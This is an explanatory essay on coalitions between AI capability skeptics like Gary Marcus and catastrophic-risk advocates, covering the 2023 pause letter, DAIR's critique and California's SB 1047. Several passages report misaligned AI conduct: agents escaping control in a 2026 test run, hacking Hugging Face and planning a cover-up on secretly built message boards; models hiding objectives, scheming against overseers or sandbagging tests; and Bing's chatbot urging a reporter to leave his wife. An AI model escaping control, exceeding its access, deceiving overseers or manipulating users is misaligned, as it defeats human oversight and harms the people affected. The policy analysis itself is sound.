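# Capability skeptics as allies of AI safety advocates in regulatory fights

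## Two kinds of concern about AI and how they can support one law

Proposals to regulate artificial intelligence draw support from people who disagree about what the technology can do. Some expect AI systems to escape human control, perhaps within a decade. Others doubt that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, will ever amount to general intelligence, but still want many of the same rules. The best-known example is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of LLMs who in 2024 backed SB 1047, a California bill sought by people worried about an AI catastrophe. How far the two groups can work together depends on what each fears and how much of that fear has to be written into the law.

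### The camps and their overlaps

A capability skeptic doubts that current AI methods, chiefly LLMs, will produce reliable general intelligence. A catastrophic-risk advocate campaigns for rules because advanced AI might cause mass casualties, loss of human control or extinction. An AI ethics critic worries mainly about harm AI does now, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and disinformation. A 2023 essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, gives typical examples of these concerns: software that marks down women's résumés, and contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay.

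Capability skepticism is a forecast about where a technology is going. The other two positions are judgments about which harms deserve a law, and the forecast does not determine those judgments. The linguist Emily Bender is both a capability skeptic and an AI ethics critic. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argued that "artificial intelligence" began in 1956 as a marketing term and has never named a coherent set of technologies. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agrees with Marcus that LLMs are an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he sees far less to fear. He has called worries about an AI takeover "ridiculously overblown" (quoted in Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, 2026).

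Doubt about AI's effects is also different from doubt about its abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society. They add that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its forecast that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks) will overcome every obstacle.

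Public debate tends to reduce these concerns to two camps. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) challenges the stereotypes that "Ethics" cares about social harm and rejects AI hype, while "Alignment" fears extinction and believes the hype. It does find real differences between the two. They disagree about the chance of autonomous agents that nobody can control, which the Ethics side thinks is negligible for the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers also tend to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But opinions also vary on whether generative AI is a real step change and whether AI companies' concentrated power is undemocratic, and many people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp.

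In October 2026, shortly before he was to partner the AI ethics critic Cathy O'Neil in a debate, Marcus published a list of present harms in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026). The list runs from deepfake pornography and phishing to surveillance and the taking of artists' work, and most of it could have come from an ethics critic. The safety movement's concerns have also widened. Justen, whose employer receives money from a major funder of AI safety work, writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the movement took in job loss and concentrated corporate power after ChatGPT's release.

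### Marcus's argument from unreliability

Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), and testified at a US Senate hearing in 2023, according to the notes to Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, a podcast debate on whether AI will end humanity. Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, made his case for alarm without superintelligence in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It runs roughly as follows:

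1. LLMs are erratic: often right, and then wrong in ways that nobody can predict.
2. Companies and users are nonetheless connecting them to the internet, to software tools and to other people.
3. The damage an agent can do depends more on its power and access than on its intelligence.
4. Widely deployed LLMs can therefore do grave harm without being superintelligent.

He named the danger "MAI risk", for "Mediocre AI". He argued that access matters more than intelligence, using a thought experiment about one idiot with the nuclear codes. His evidence that people were giving AI systems access included Adept.AI, a company that had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate nearly any software. In his Senate testimony, which TIME published, he pointed to AutoGPT, a program that gave a language model direct internet access and the ability to write source code.

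The thought experiment works, but it doesn't account for every harm. Plain error can wipe a database or crash a power grid if somebody has connected the model to one, but it is harder to see how error alone produces a new pathogen. Marcus accounts for such harms by bringing in malicious people. He drew on a Europol report about LLMs in fraud, propaganda and terrorism, and reasoned that terrorists with such tools might start a nuclear war or spread something worse than covid-19. This part of the argument assumes that models are competent enough to be useful to a criminal. That assumption is modest and by now easy to grant, but it does not follow from the models' unreliability.

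In September 2026 Marcus summarized his position as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. Marcus (2026) explained in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that his estimate is low because people live all over the planet, vary genetically and are resilient, so humanity would suffer casualties but survive if machines tried to take over. His p(dystopia) covers lesser catastrophes, including engineered pathogens, wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He thinks the danger is that people keep giving more power to machines that are too unreliable to trust, not that the machines are "too smart".

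Gary Marcus was already worried about poorly controlled AI in June 2023, when he told an interviewer that extinction did not much concern him "at least for now" but that systems without good controls did (Taipei Times, 2023). By October 2026 he was warning on television that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation would not prevent it, as Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026). His skepticism does not extend to AGI as such. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he doubted that LLMs would deliver the promised revolution but thought that AGI could. He had also used the "dress rehearsal" image in 2023, adding that the technology to come might be even harder to control, a point on which catastrophic-risk advocates would agree with him.

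### Danger that grows with capability

The catastrophic-risk argument assumes that developers will succeed in building very capable AI. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) records that Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Senate in 2023 that he studies how people can keep power, permanently, over "entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". Jha and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind this concern. Developers build systems that pursue goals, but those goals may differ from the ones the developers meant, because human interests are hard to specify. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more capability and influence, so a capable system has reason to seek both, and to hide its real objective until people can no longer interfere. Each of these steps gets more worrying as the system becomes more capable. The result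 is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, as quoted by Futrelle in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026).

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows how the two arguments can draw on the same facts. During a test run, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. They planned the attack and an attempted cover-up on message boards they had secretly built. Futrelle notes that the agents were persistent and well coordinated but showed no superhuman intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated, said the episode felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Someone who agrees with Marcus would see it as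 the result of companies giving untrustworthy software access to the internet.

Jha and colleagues distinguish "harms from incompetence" from "harms from misdirected competence", and a break-in organised by 1,200 agents looks more like the second. Marcus can still call it unreliability, because by reliable AI he means AI that follows instructions consistently. He observes that no search engine has ever broken out of a sandbox by itself. His "unreliable" therefore covers both a model that invents a fact and one that doesn't follow its instructions, and much of his common ground with catastrophic-risk advocates is concern about the second kind of failure.

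The two sides can want opposite things from engineers. Someone worried about incompetence would see only benefit in reducing hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that LLMs produce. A catastrophic-risk advocate might object to the same improvement, since a model that better understands its situation could also be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming on their tests. Lawmakers can require companies to test, disclose and pay for damage without settling this disagreement.

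### Agreement on the measure without agreement on the reason

Constitutional lawyers call this sort of bargain an incompletely theorized agreement, a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People agree on a particular measure but not on the reasons for it. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) brought the idea into AI policy, with scholars of "near-term" and "long-term" problems in mind. It sets two conditions for such an agreement. The underlying disagreement must seem intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because the parties lack the time to argue it through, and both sides must want to address an urgent practical problem. The paper's most prominent precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

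They suggest four areas where it could work for AI: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, regulation of military AI, protection of public debate from AI-enabled disinformation, and limits on tools that let authorities steer what citizens see and think. For example, two scholars may support the same rule on cautious publication, one because language models spread misinformation and the other because they fear the long-term effects of developing advanced AI openly. Such measures also don't assume that AI will advance, and they remain relevant if it does.

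Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because parties who never examined their differences do not know when they will start to disagree. The agreements are also stopgaps, and settling early on one policy may end a discussion that would have led everyone to a better one. At worst, the parties may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" instead of a policy, which ends their argument about principles without giving them a usable rule. Stix and Maas advise tying any agreement to concrete, actionable measures.

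Stix and Maas did not mainly have capability skeptics in mind as partners, and an agreement with skeptics seems especially at risk of being brittle. Disputes about values can go unresolved for generations, but every new model brings fresh evidence about what LLMs can do. That evidence may lead an ally whose support rests on a forecast to leave the alliance or become more entrenched. Marcus is a more reliable partner than most in this respect, because his case for regulation requires only that present systems misbehave and that people keep connecting them to things.

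Two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made the most specific attempt to identify shared measures. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists", roughly the catastrophic-risk advocates and the AI ethics critics, was making it easier for technology lobbyists to get their way. They proposed measures that each side could accept for its own reasons. They stated two separate reasons outright only for incident tracking and disclosure. For the other measures they argued from a common need, and the reasons below apply that need to what each side fears.

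| Measure | Reason for an AI ethics critic | Reason for a catastrophic-risk advocate |
|---|---|---|
| AI expertise in government | Agencies need skilled staff to police biased or intrusive systems already in use | Agencies need skilled staff to keep pace with developers and resist manipulation by them |
| Better measurement science | Reproducible tests expose harms that marketing departments leave out | Reproducible tests show how close a model is to dangerous abilities |
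| Third-party audits | Companies stop grading their own effects on the public | Outsiders check dangerous capabilities and the developer's precautions |
| Incident tracking and disclosure | Records show present harm that regulators can act on | Records show failures that more powerful models may repeat |
| Clear liability | People whom AI harms today can make its developer pay | Developers have a financial reason to prevent very large harms |

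Several of these measures have models in other industries. Arnold and Toner would have federal agencies buy at least some AI systems only if an independent auditor has certified them. A board would supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Incident reports would go to a public body with powers to investigate, as in aviation. Supporting these measures doesn't require a view on whether LLMs lead to AGI, so capability skeptics can support them too. Someone who thinks the products are erratic has good reason to want them tested and their makers held liable.

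Three weeks after the article appeared, Toner testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher and a leading AI ethics critic, according to the witness list in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). In her written testimony, *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) called for rigorous measurement of data and models, due diligence and transparency. Her requests cover a good part of Arnold and Toner's list, though she comes from the other camp, but two witnesses with similar requests are still some way from a coalition.

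People with different concerns about AI can support the same measure but disagree about what it should require. Jha and colleagues accept that third-party evaluation could serve people worried about rogue AI, about hidden backdoors and about the careless release of unreliable products. But evaluations differ widely in method and subject. A regulator could end up paying for tests of whether a model can copy itself when the pressing worry was demographic bias, or the reverse. Jha and colleagues fault the European Union's AI Act for mandating audits without distinguishing between the two. A statute that requires only an "independent audit" leaves the disagreement to whoever writes the list of tests. The researchers who would design those tests belong to communities that mostly cite their own members, according to a 2025 citation analysis that Jha and colleagues discuss.

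## The 2023 pause letter and the coalition that did not form

An early and very public test of such an alliance came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). FLI asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not quickly arrange a pause themselves. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. FLI also wanted lasting measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, certification, and liability for harm that AI causes.

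Most of those lasting measures resemble the ones Arnold and Toner proposed a year later as common ground, but the argument around them was harder to share. The letter's first sentence referred to AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and everyone who signed put their name to the four questions in its second paragraph. Two were about propaganda and lost jobs, concerns that any AI ethics critic might have raised. The other two were about losing control of civilization and about developing "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

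Most signatories had no chance to negotiate the letter's wording. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the text after consulting Stuart Russell, the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it.

### Why Marcus signed

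By the time Marcus saw the letter, it was final and about 30 prominent people had signed. In an essay soon afterwards, he explained that he signed without expecting a moratorium, because he thought it was time for critics "to speak up in a coordinated way". He strongly objected to two things in the text but "held [his] nose". He thought the letter made too much of how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive, and that nobody could apply its main criterion because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. He also saw no obvious way to enforce a pause, and thought China might carry on.

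The list of signatories outweighed all this for Marcus, who wanted to build bridges to people he often disagreed with, such as Bengio and Elon Musk, and not only to "an echo chamber of my besties". His worry had also risen over the previous year from six to nine on a ten-point scale, which he attributed more to the behaviour of companies than to technical progress. In February Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Marcus was sure Microsoft would take it offline, but the company added some restrictions and kept it running.

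His reasons were fairly typical. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37, 21 of them in interviews. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that releasing products nobody understood was "just bad engineering" and wanted to alert regulators.

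The sample is small and self-selected, and it includes only signatories. Still, it is good evidence that the letter worked as an incompletely theorized agreement for some of its supporters. They signed because they wanted a public warning, even though they did not share some of the letter's reasons. Respondents also agreed on fairly little. Struckman and Kupiec found that all of them thought AI development was moving too fast, but some thought a pause was the wrong request.

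### A moratorium on deployment

Marcus was among those who would have asked for something else. A month before the letter, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of the Canadian parliament, had written an essay titled *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* It considered three options for governments. They could let companies regulate themselves, or they could ban the new systems outright, in line with the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's call for AI companies to shut down their research. The essay recommended a course between the two: let research continue under rules, and pause large-scale deployment until regulators had a framework for judging safety. Its example of large-scale deployment was a company rolling out an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of customers.

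Marcus and Rempel Garner wanted authorities to evaluate major AI applications the way they evaluate new drugs, with severe penalties for misuse. A new drug goes to a small group of patients first, then to larger groups, and regulators let it proceed only when the evidence from each trial is good enough. The two cited thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, as an example of what happens when oversight is loose.

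FLI wanted to halt the training of larger models for at least six months, which makes sense if the danger lies in what the next model will be able to do. It did not specify what would count as success. Marcus and Rempel Garner wanted instead to keep each product off the mass market until its maker could show that it was safe. Their case rested on things that had already happened, such as the Bing episode and a science fiction publisher having to suspend submissions because it received so many machine-written stories. They also mentioned technologies "that may exceed human cognitive capabilities", but their proposal did not depend on that forecast.

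Catastrophic-risk advocates can reasonably object that Marcus's proposed ban on deployment does nothing about a model that causes harm before release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got out during a test run, so a rule about mass-market products would not have covered them. Skeptics found the proposal easier to support partly because it left out the stage before release, which was the letter's main concern.

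### The refusal from DAIR

On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Gebru, DAIR's founder, had co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her. The four objected to the FLI letter's first footnote, which cited their paper on the dangers of large language models, "Stochastic Parrots", in support of the sentence about "human-competitive intelligence". FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, answered that citing someone only means "we claim they're endorsing that sentence", as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. This was a weak defence, because that sentence contained the phrase they disputed.

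The four agreed with several of FLI's recommendations and had themselves proposed provenance and watermarking systems in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

The first was that hype does harm by itself. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes in full, they argued that inflated language about automated systems leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. People then trust the output of ChatGPT and similar products too readily, and hold the system responsible instead of the people who built it. On this view, the talk of digital minds was more of the same hype, and a sound proposal could not excuse it.

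The four also objected to FLI's philosophy. They called it a longtermist organisation, one that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future, and associated it with hopes of colonizing space and creating trillions of digital people. They pointed instead to three present harms, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces: exploited workers and stolen data, an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also disliked FLI's framing of the pause as giving society "a chance to adapt". They replied that the race to build larger models was a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive", and that people could decide more about it than its speed.

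DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* instead urged regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar complaint. The institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training* quotes her as saying that the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

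Some of the critics held views very close to Marcus's. Mitchell, like him, said it was unclear which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher FLI had cited, had argued in a paper that AI already in use could worsen dangers such as nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Her argument was nearly the same as Marcus's own case for alarm, but she used it to criticize the letter he had signed.

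### Marcus's answer to the critics

Marcus thought DAIR's conclusion was reasonable but its tone was disastrous. He wrote that the statement "went for blood rather than seeking common ground" and treated exploitative practices as "the focus" of concern when they should have been "a focus". He compared this to cancer researchers belittling people who work on car safety. Marcus argued that misinformation, cybercrime and exploitation were all reasons to rein in errant software, and that ranking one above the rest divided people who wanted the same restraint. He supposed that opponents of regulation were "probably cackling". He also found it hard to believe that Gebru and Bender, after all their criticism of LLMs, thought building GPT-5 was a great idea.

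Marcus was right that the two sides agreed on more than their dispute suggested, but he was less fair about the DAIR statement. He asked why it had not also mentioned mass misinformation, when one of the three harms it listed was synthetic media that "endangers our information ecosystem". He also didn't answer its point about hype. He treated the forecast of imminent general intelligence as an exaggeration that a signatory could tolerate for the sake of the alliance. Gebru and her co-authors thought that repeating it would mislead the public and help the companies they wanted to restrain. If they were right about that, signing would have hurt their own effort to slow those companies down.

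One reader who commented on Marcus's essay suggested that critics who wanted a pause for other reasons could write their own petitions, so that several separate arguments would support the same demand. That might have suited Marcus, but it would have done less for DAIR's authors, since the priorities they gave regulators did not include a halt to training.

### Marcus and Hinton

Marcus had more success with Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. Hinton had left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. The two had been intellectual opponents for years. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus wrote that Hinton hates symbols, the explicit rules and variables that Marcus thinks AI needs. Hinton also believes that neural networks "understand" the world, and Marcus disagrees. Marcus supposed,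 too, that Hinton expected general intelligence sooner than Marcus himself did.

Marcus still endorsed what Hinton told The New York Times. Hinton worried that false images and text would leave people unable to tell what was true, that bad actors would misuse AI, and that future systems might be dangerous because they learn unexpected behaviour from their data. "I agree with every word," Marcus wrote. He had just called, in a TED talk and in The Economist, for an international agency for AI, a neutral nonprofit that would look for technical and political solutions. Hinton wanted leading scientists to work together on ways to control the technology, and thought they should not scale it up further until they knew whether they could control it.

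Marcus described these positions as very similar. They overlap, but Hinton had not proposed an agency, and his remark about scaling is closer to FLI's pause than to the deployment ban Marcus preferred. The two men shared some worries but agreed only loosely on policy. At the end of May, Hinton joined more than 350 researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). Marcus did not sign. Several of the signatories were building such systems, and he told the Taipei Times that it was fair to ask why they were working on AI at all if they really believed in the risk.

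Marcus had blamed the ethics critics for setting one harm above all others, but Hinton ranked harms too. Asked on CNN about Gebru and other whistleblowers, he said her concerns were not as "existential" as his. Gebru and other digital-rights advocates responded with an open letter about what they saw as a debate dominated by white men. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* announced the letter.

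### The forecast in the text

Marcus could sign the pause letter despite doubting its forecast because he cared about its demand. The extinction statement made no demand that could outweigh a skeptic's doubts about the forecast. Gebru refused to sign the pause letter but signed another statement against AI harms in 2023, as did researchers from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. After sharing that statement, Alondra Nelson, a former Biden official, cited a separate opinion from a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group held that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention. A skeptic can accept "uncertain hazards" without accepting any claim about digital minds.

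The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could have argued for its pause without the forecast. In an FAQ published on the same day as DAIR's reply, FLI answered the question "What if I still think AGI is hype?" by saying that this was fine. Whatever anyone thought about general intelligence, criminals could misuse existing systems and consumers could be misled by them. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. Marcus already accepted these reasons. DAIR might still have stayed away, given its distrust of FLI and its different priorities for regulators, but the charge of hype would have been much harder to make. Because FLI put the forecast in the letter and the reasons for skeptics in the FAQ, people who agreed on much of what companies should do spent the following weeks arguing about digital minds.

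## Gary Marcus's case for California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which gave skeptics and catastrophic-risk advocates legislation to argue about instead of a letter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

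Gary Marcus defended SB 1047 in two essays and an open letter in 2024. He thought the bill was too weak from the start and even weaker by the end, but he still wanted it to pass.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put its main duties on developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a model would count as covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, someone else's covered model would also count as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would update the two computing thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which would be adjusted for inflation.

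Those duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which the text defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence
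- other grave harms of comparable severity

The model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere did not count. A model would not have to be especially intelligent to fall under the third item. An erratic, unsupervised agent that wrecked $500 million of property could arguably qualify, which is close to what Marcus called "MAI risk" in 2023.

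Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer had chosen and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

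The bill therefore covered the stage before release, which Marcus's proposed ban on deployment had left out, without imposing the halt to training that the Future of Life Institute had wanted. Under the bill, a company whose agents escaped during a test run, as OpenAI's did in 2026, would already have needed security measures and a way to shut the agents down, provided its model was large enough to be covered.

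From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. It would have had to publish its protocol and the audit report, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the state's Attorney General access to the full versions. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Civil penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. Courts could also have awarded damages.

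Employees and contractors could report a developer to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not stop them or retaliate. They needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the law or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was below the size threshold or the employer had broken no law.

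### The August amendments

An earlier draft had been stricter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported that Anthropic offered in the summer to support the bill if legislators made certain changes. The company wanted much less enforcement before harm occurred, no new state agency, no mention of perjury, and no rule requiring large cloud providers to check who their customers are. On 15 August Wiener conceded most of this but kept the rule for cloud providers. Calvin listed the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the draft before the California Legislature on 3 July with the final text.

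| Provision | Draft of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model will not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division under a board of five | An existing state agency under a board of nine |
| Yearly certification | Under penalty of perjury | A signed statement without the perjury clause |
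| Civil penalties for safety violations | For any violation from 2026 | Only if the violation causes harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Safety protocol | Goes to the new division | Developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Fine-tuning that makes a company a developer | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, and more than $10 million |

Under reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, a developer must take the precautions that a reasonable person would take in its position. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that "reasonable assurance" was probably stricter. But courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care and far less on reasonable assurance, so the change probably made the standard less strict and more legally certain. Brookings thought that removing the perjury clause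 might matter little. Only a person who knowingly lied could have committed perjury, and prosecutors rarely bring the charge.

The change to penalties mattered more. The July draft would have let the Attorney General seek a fine from a developer that never wrote a protocol, even if nobody had been harmed. The final text removed that power. It still let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, but Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

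### Li's objections and Marcus's reply

On 6 August, while the July draft was still current, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill would punish developers, shackle open-source software and cripple academic research (Li 2024, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*). Marcus replied in an open letter that went through her claims and asked her to reconsider.

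Li first complained that the original developer would be liable when somebody else misused its model, although no developer can predict every possible use. Marcus replied that the bill did not require this, only "reasonable safeguards" against a few specific, very serious harms. He was mostly right. The July draft stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, and a developer that had met its duties would not have broken the law merely because a disaster followed.

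But Marcus made the draft sound simpler than it was. Its list of critical harms ended with an open-ended category of comparably grave harms. One of his examples, AI models autonomously committing serious felonies, came from wording that legislators had already replaced. Besides safeguards, the draft required developers to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Li also had a point about misuse. The draft covered harm that a model "enabled", including through copies that other people had altered, so a developer that neglected its precautions could have been liable for what someone else did. Legislators narrowed the phrase to "materially enabled" in August.

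The dispute over shutdown was more evenly matched. Li wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if they feared somebody might delete it. Developers publish open models for anyone to download and modify. Marcus answered that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control.

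The bill's history supports Marcus's account of what the rule was for. An early June draft expressly exempted openly licensed models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then told legislators that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models "they themselves control". The July draft was less clear. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it did not limit the second item to models the developer controlled.

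Marcus's reading is still possible because the draft counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. A copy on a stranger's computer would therefore be a derivative that the developer did not control. Brookings concluded that the text was ambiguous and did not call Li's claim a plain misrepresentation. In the final version, legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the second item as well. Marcus had the better reading. Li's also had some basis in the text, but she presented it as certain.

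Developers of open models had more reason to worry about liability than about a kill switch. A jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care. Brookings pointed out that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

Marcus was right that many of the bill's requirements did not cover universities and small companies. He told Li that these requirements applied only to training runs of $100 million or more, and that companies able to pay for those are not "little tech". Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that universities would come under the bill if governments funded them properly. However, a university that could spend $100 million on training one model would pose much the same risks as a company.

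The July draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so smaller companies might have come to count as developers under the bill as computing became cheaper. The August amendments closed this gap with the $10 million threshold.

Marcus did not answer Li's indirect argument. She worried that students and academics would lose access to large open models if companies stopped publishing them, and exempting universities from the bill would not prevent that. The seriousness of the problem would have depended on how many companies withheld their models, which neither Marcus nor Li tried to estimate. Li did not mention that the bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for the sort of research she wanted the state to support.

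Marcus also complained that Li offered no concrete way to deal with mass casualties, weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks. The complaint was fair, because although Li called for a "moonshot mentality" in public AI research and offered to work with Wiener on better legislation, she proposed no rule for those dangers. She had also objected that the bill did not cover bias and deepfakes. Marcus did not reply to this in his letter, and later in August he made much the same criticism himself.

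Marcus's last point was that pharmaceutical, aviation and car companies all have to evaluate their products against safety standards. He quoted *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which says that sandwich shops and hairdressers face more regulation than AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks. This is a good reply to somebody who thinks AI should have no rules of its own, but it doesn't address Li's objection. She had called legislation "critical" to the safe advancement of AI and objected to the design of this bill.

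### Why Marcus wanted even the weakened bill

Before the exchange with Li, Marcus defended the bill against Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur and investor, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. Ng had objected that no builder of AI models could ensure that nobody would use one to cause $500 million in damage. Marcus wrote that Ng seemed happy to let society pay for such damage, as it once paid for the damage from factories' toxic chemicals. He compared AI to explosives, which have legitimate uses but are subject to rules on how companies make them, whom they sell them to and what they report.

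Marcus also thought the rules would cost companies little to follow. Seven companies had already promised President Biden they would test their products for safety, and anyone who could afford a $100 million training run could "easily fill out some paperwork and run a few tests". He did not trust companies to keep such promises without a law. His example was Microsoft Recall, which regularly took screenshots of whatever its user was doing. Two weeks after he criticised it, it came out that the database indexing the screenshots was in plain text on computers without special encryption.

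The bill fell well short of what Marcus wanted. It did not create an approval process like the one for drugs, which he had called for in 2023, and private citizens could not sue AI companies under it. He wrote that legislators should be making it "stronger, not weaker".

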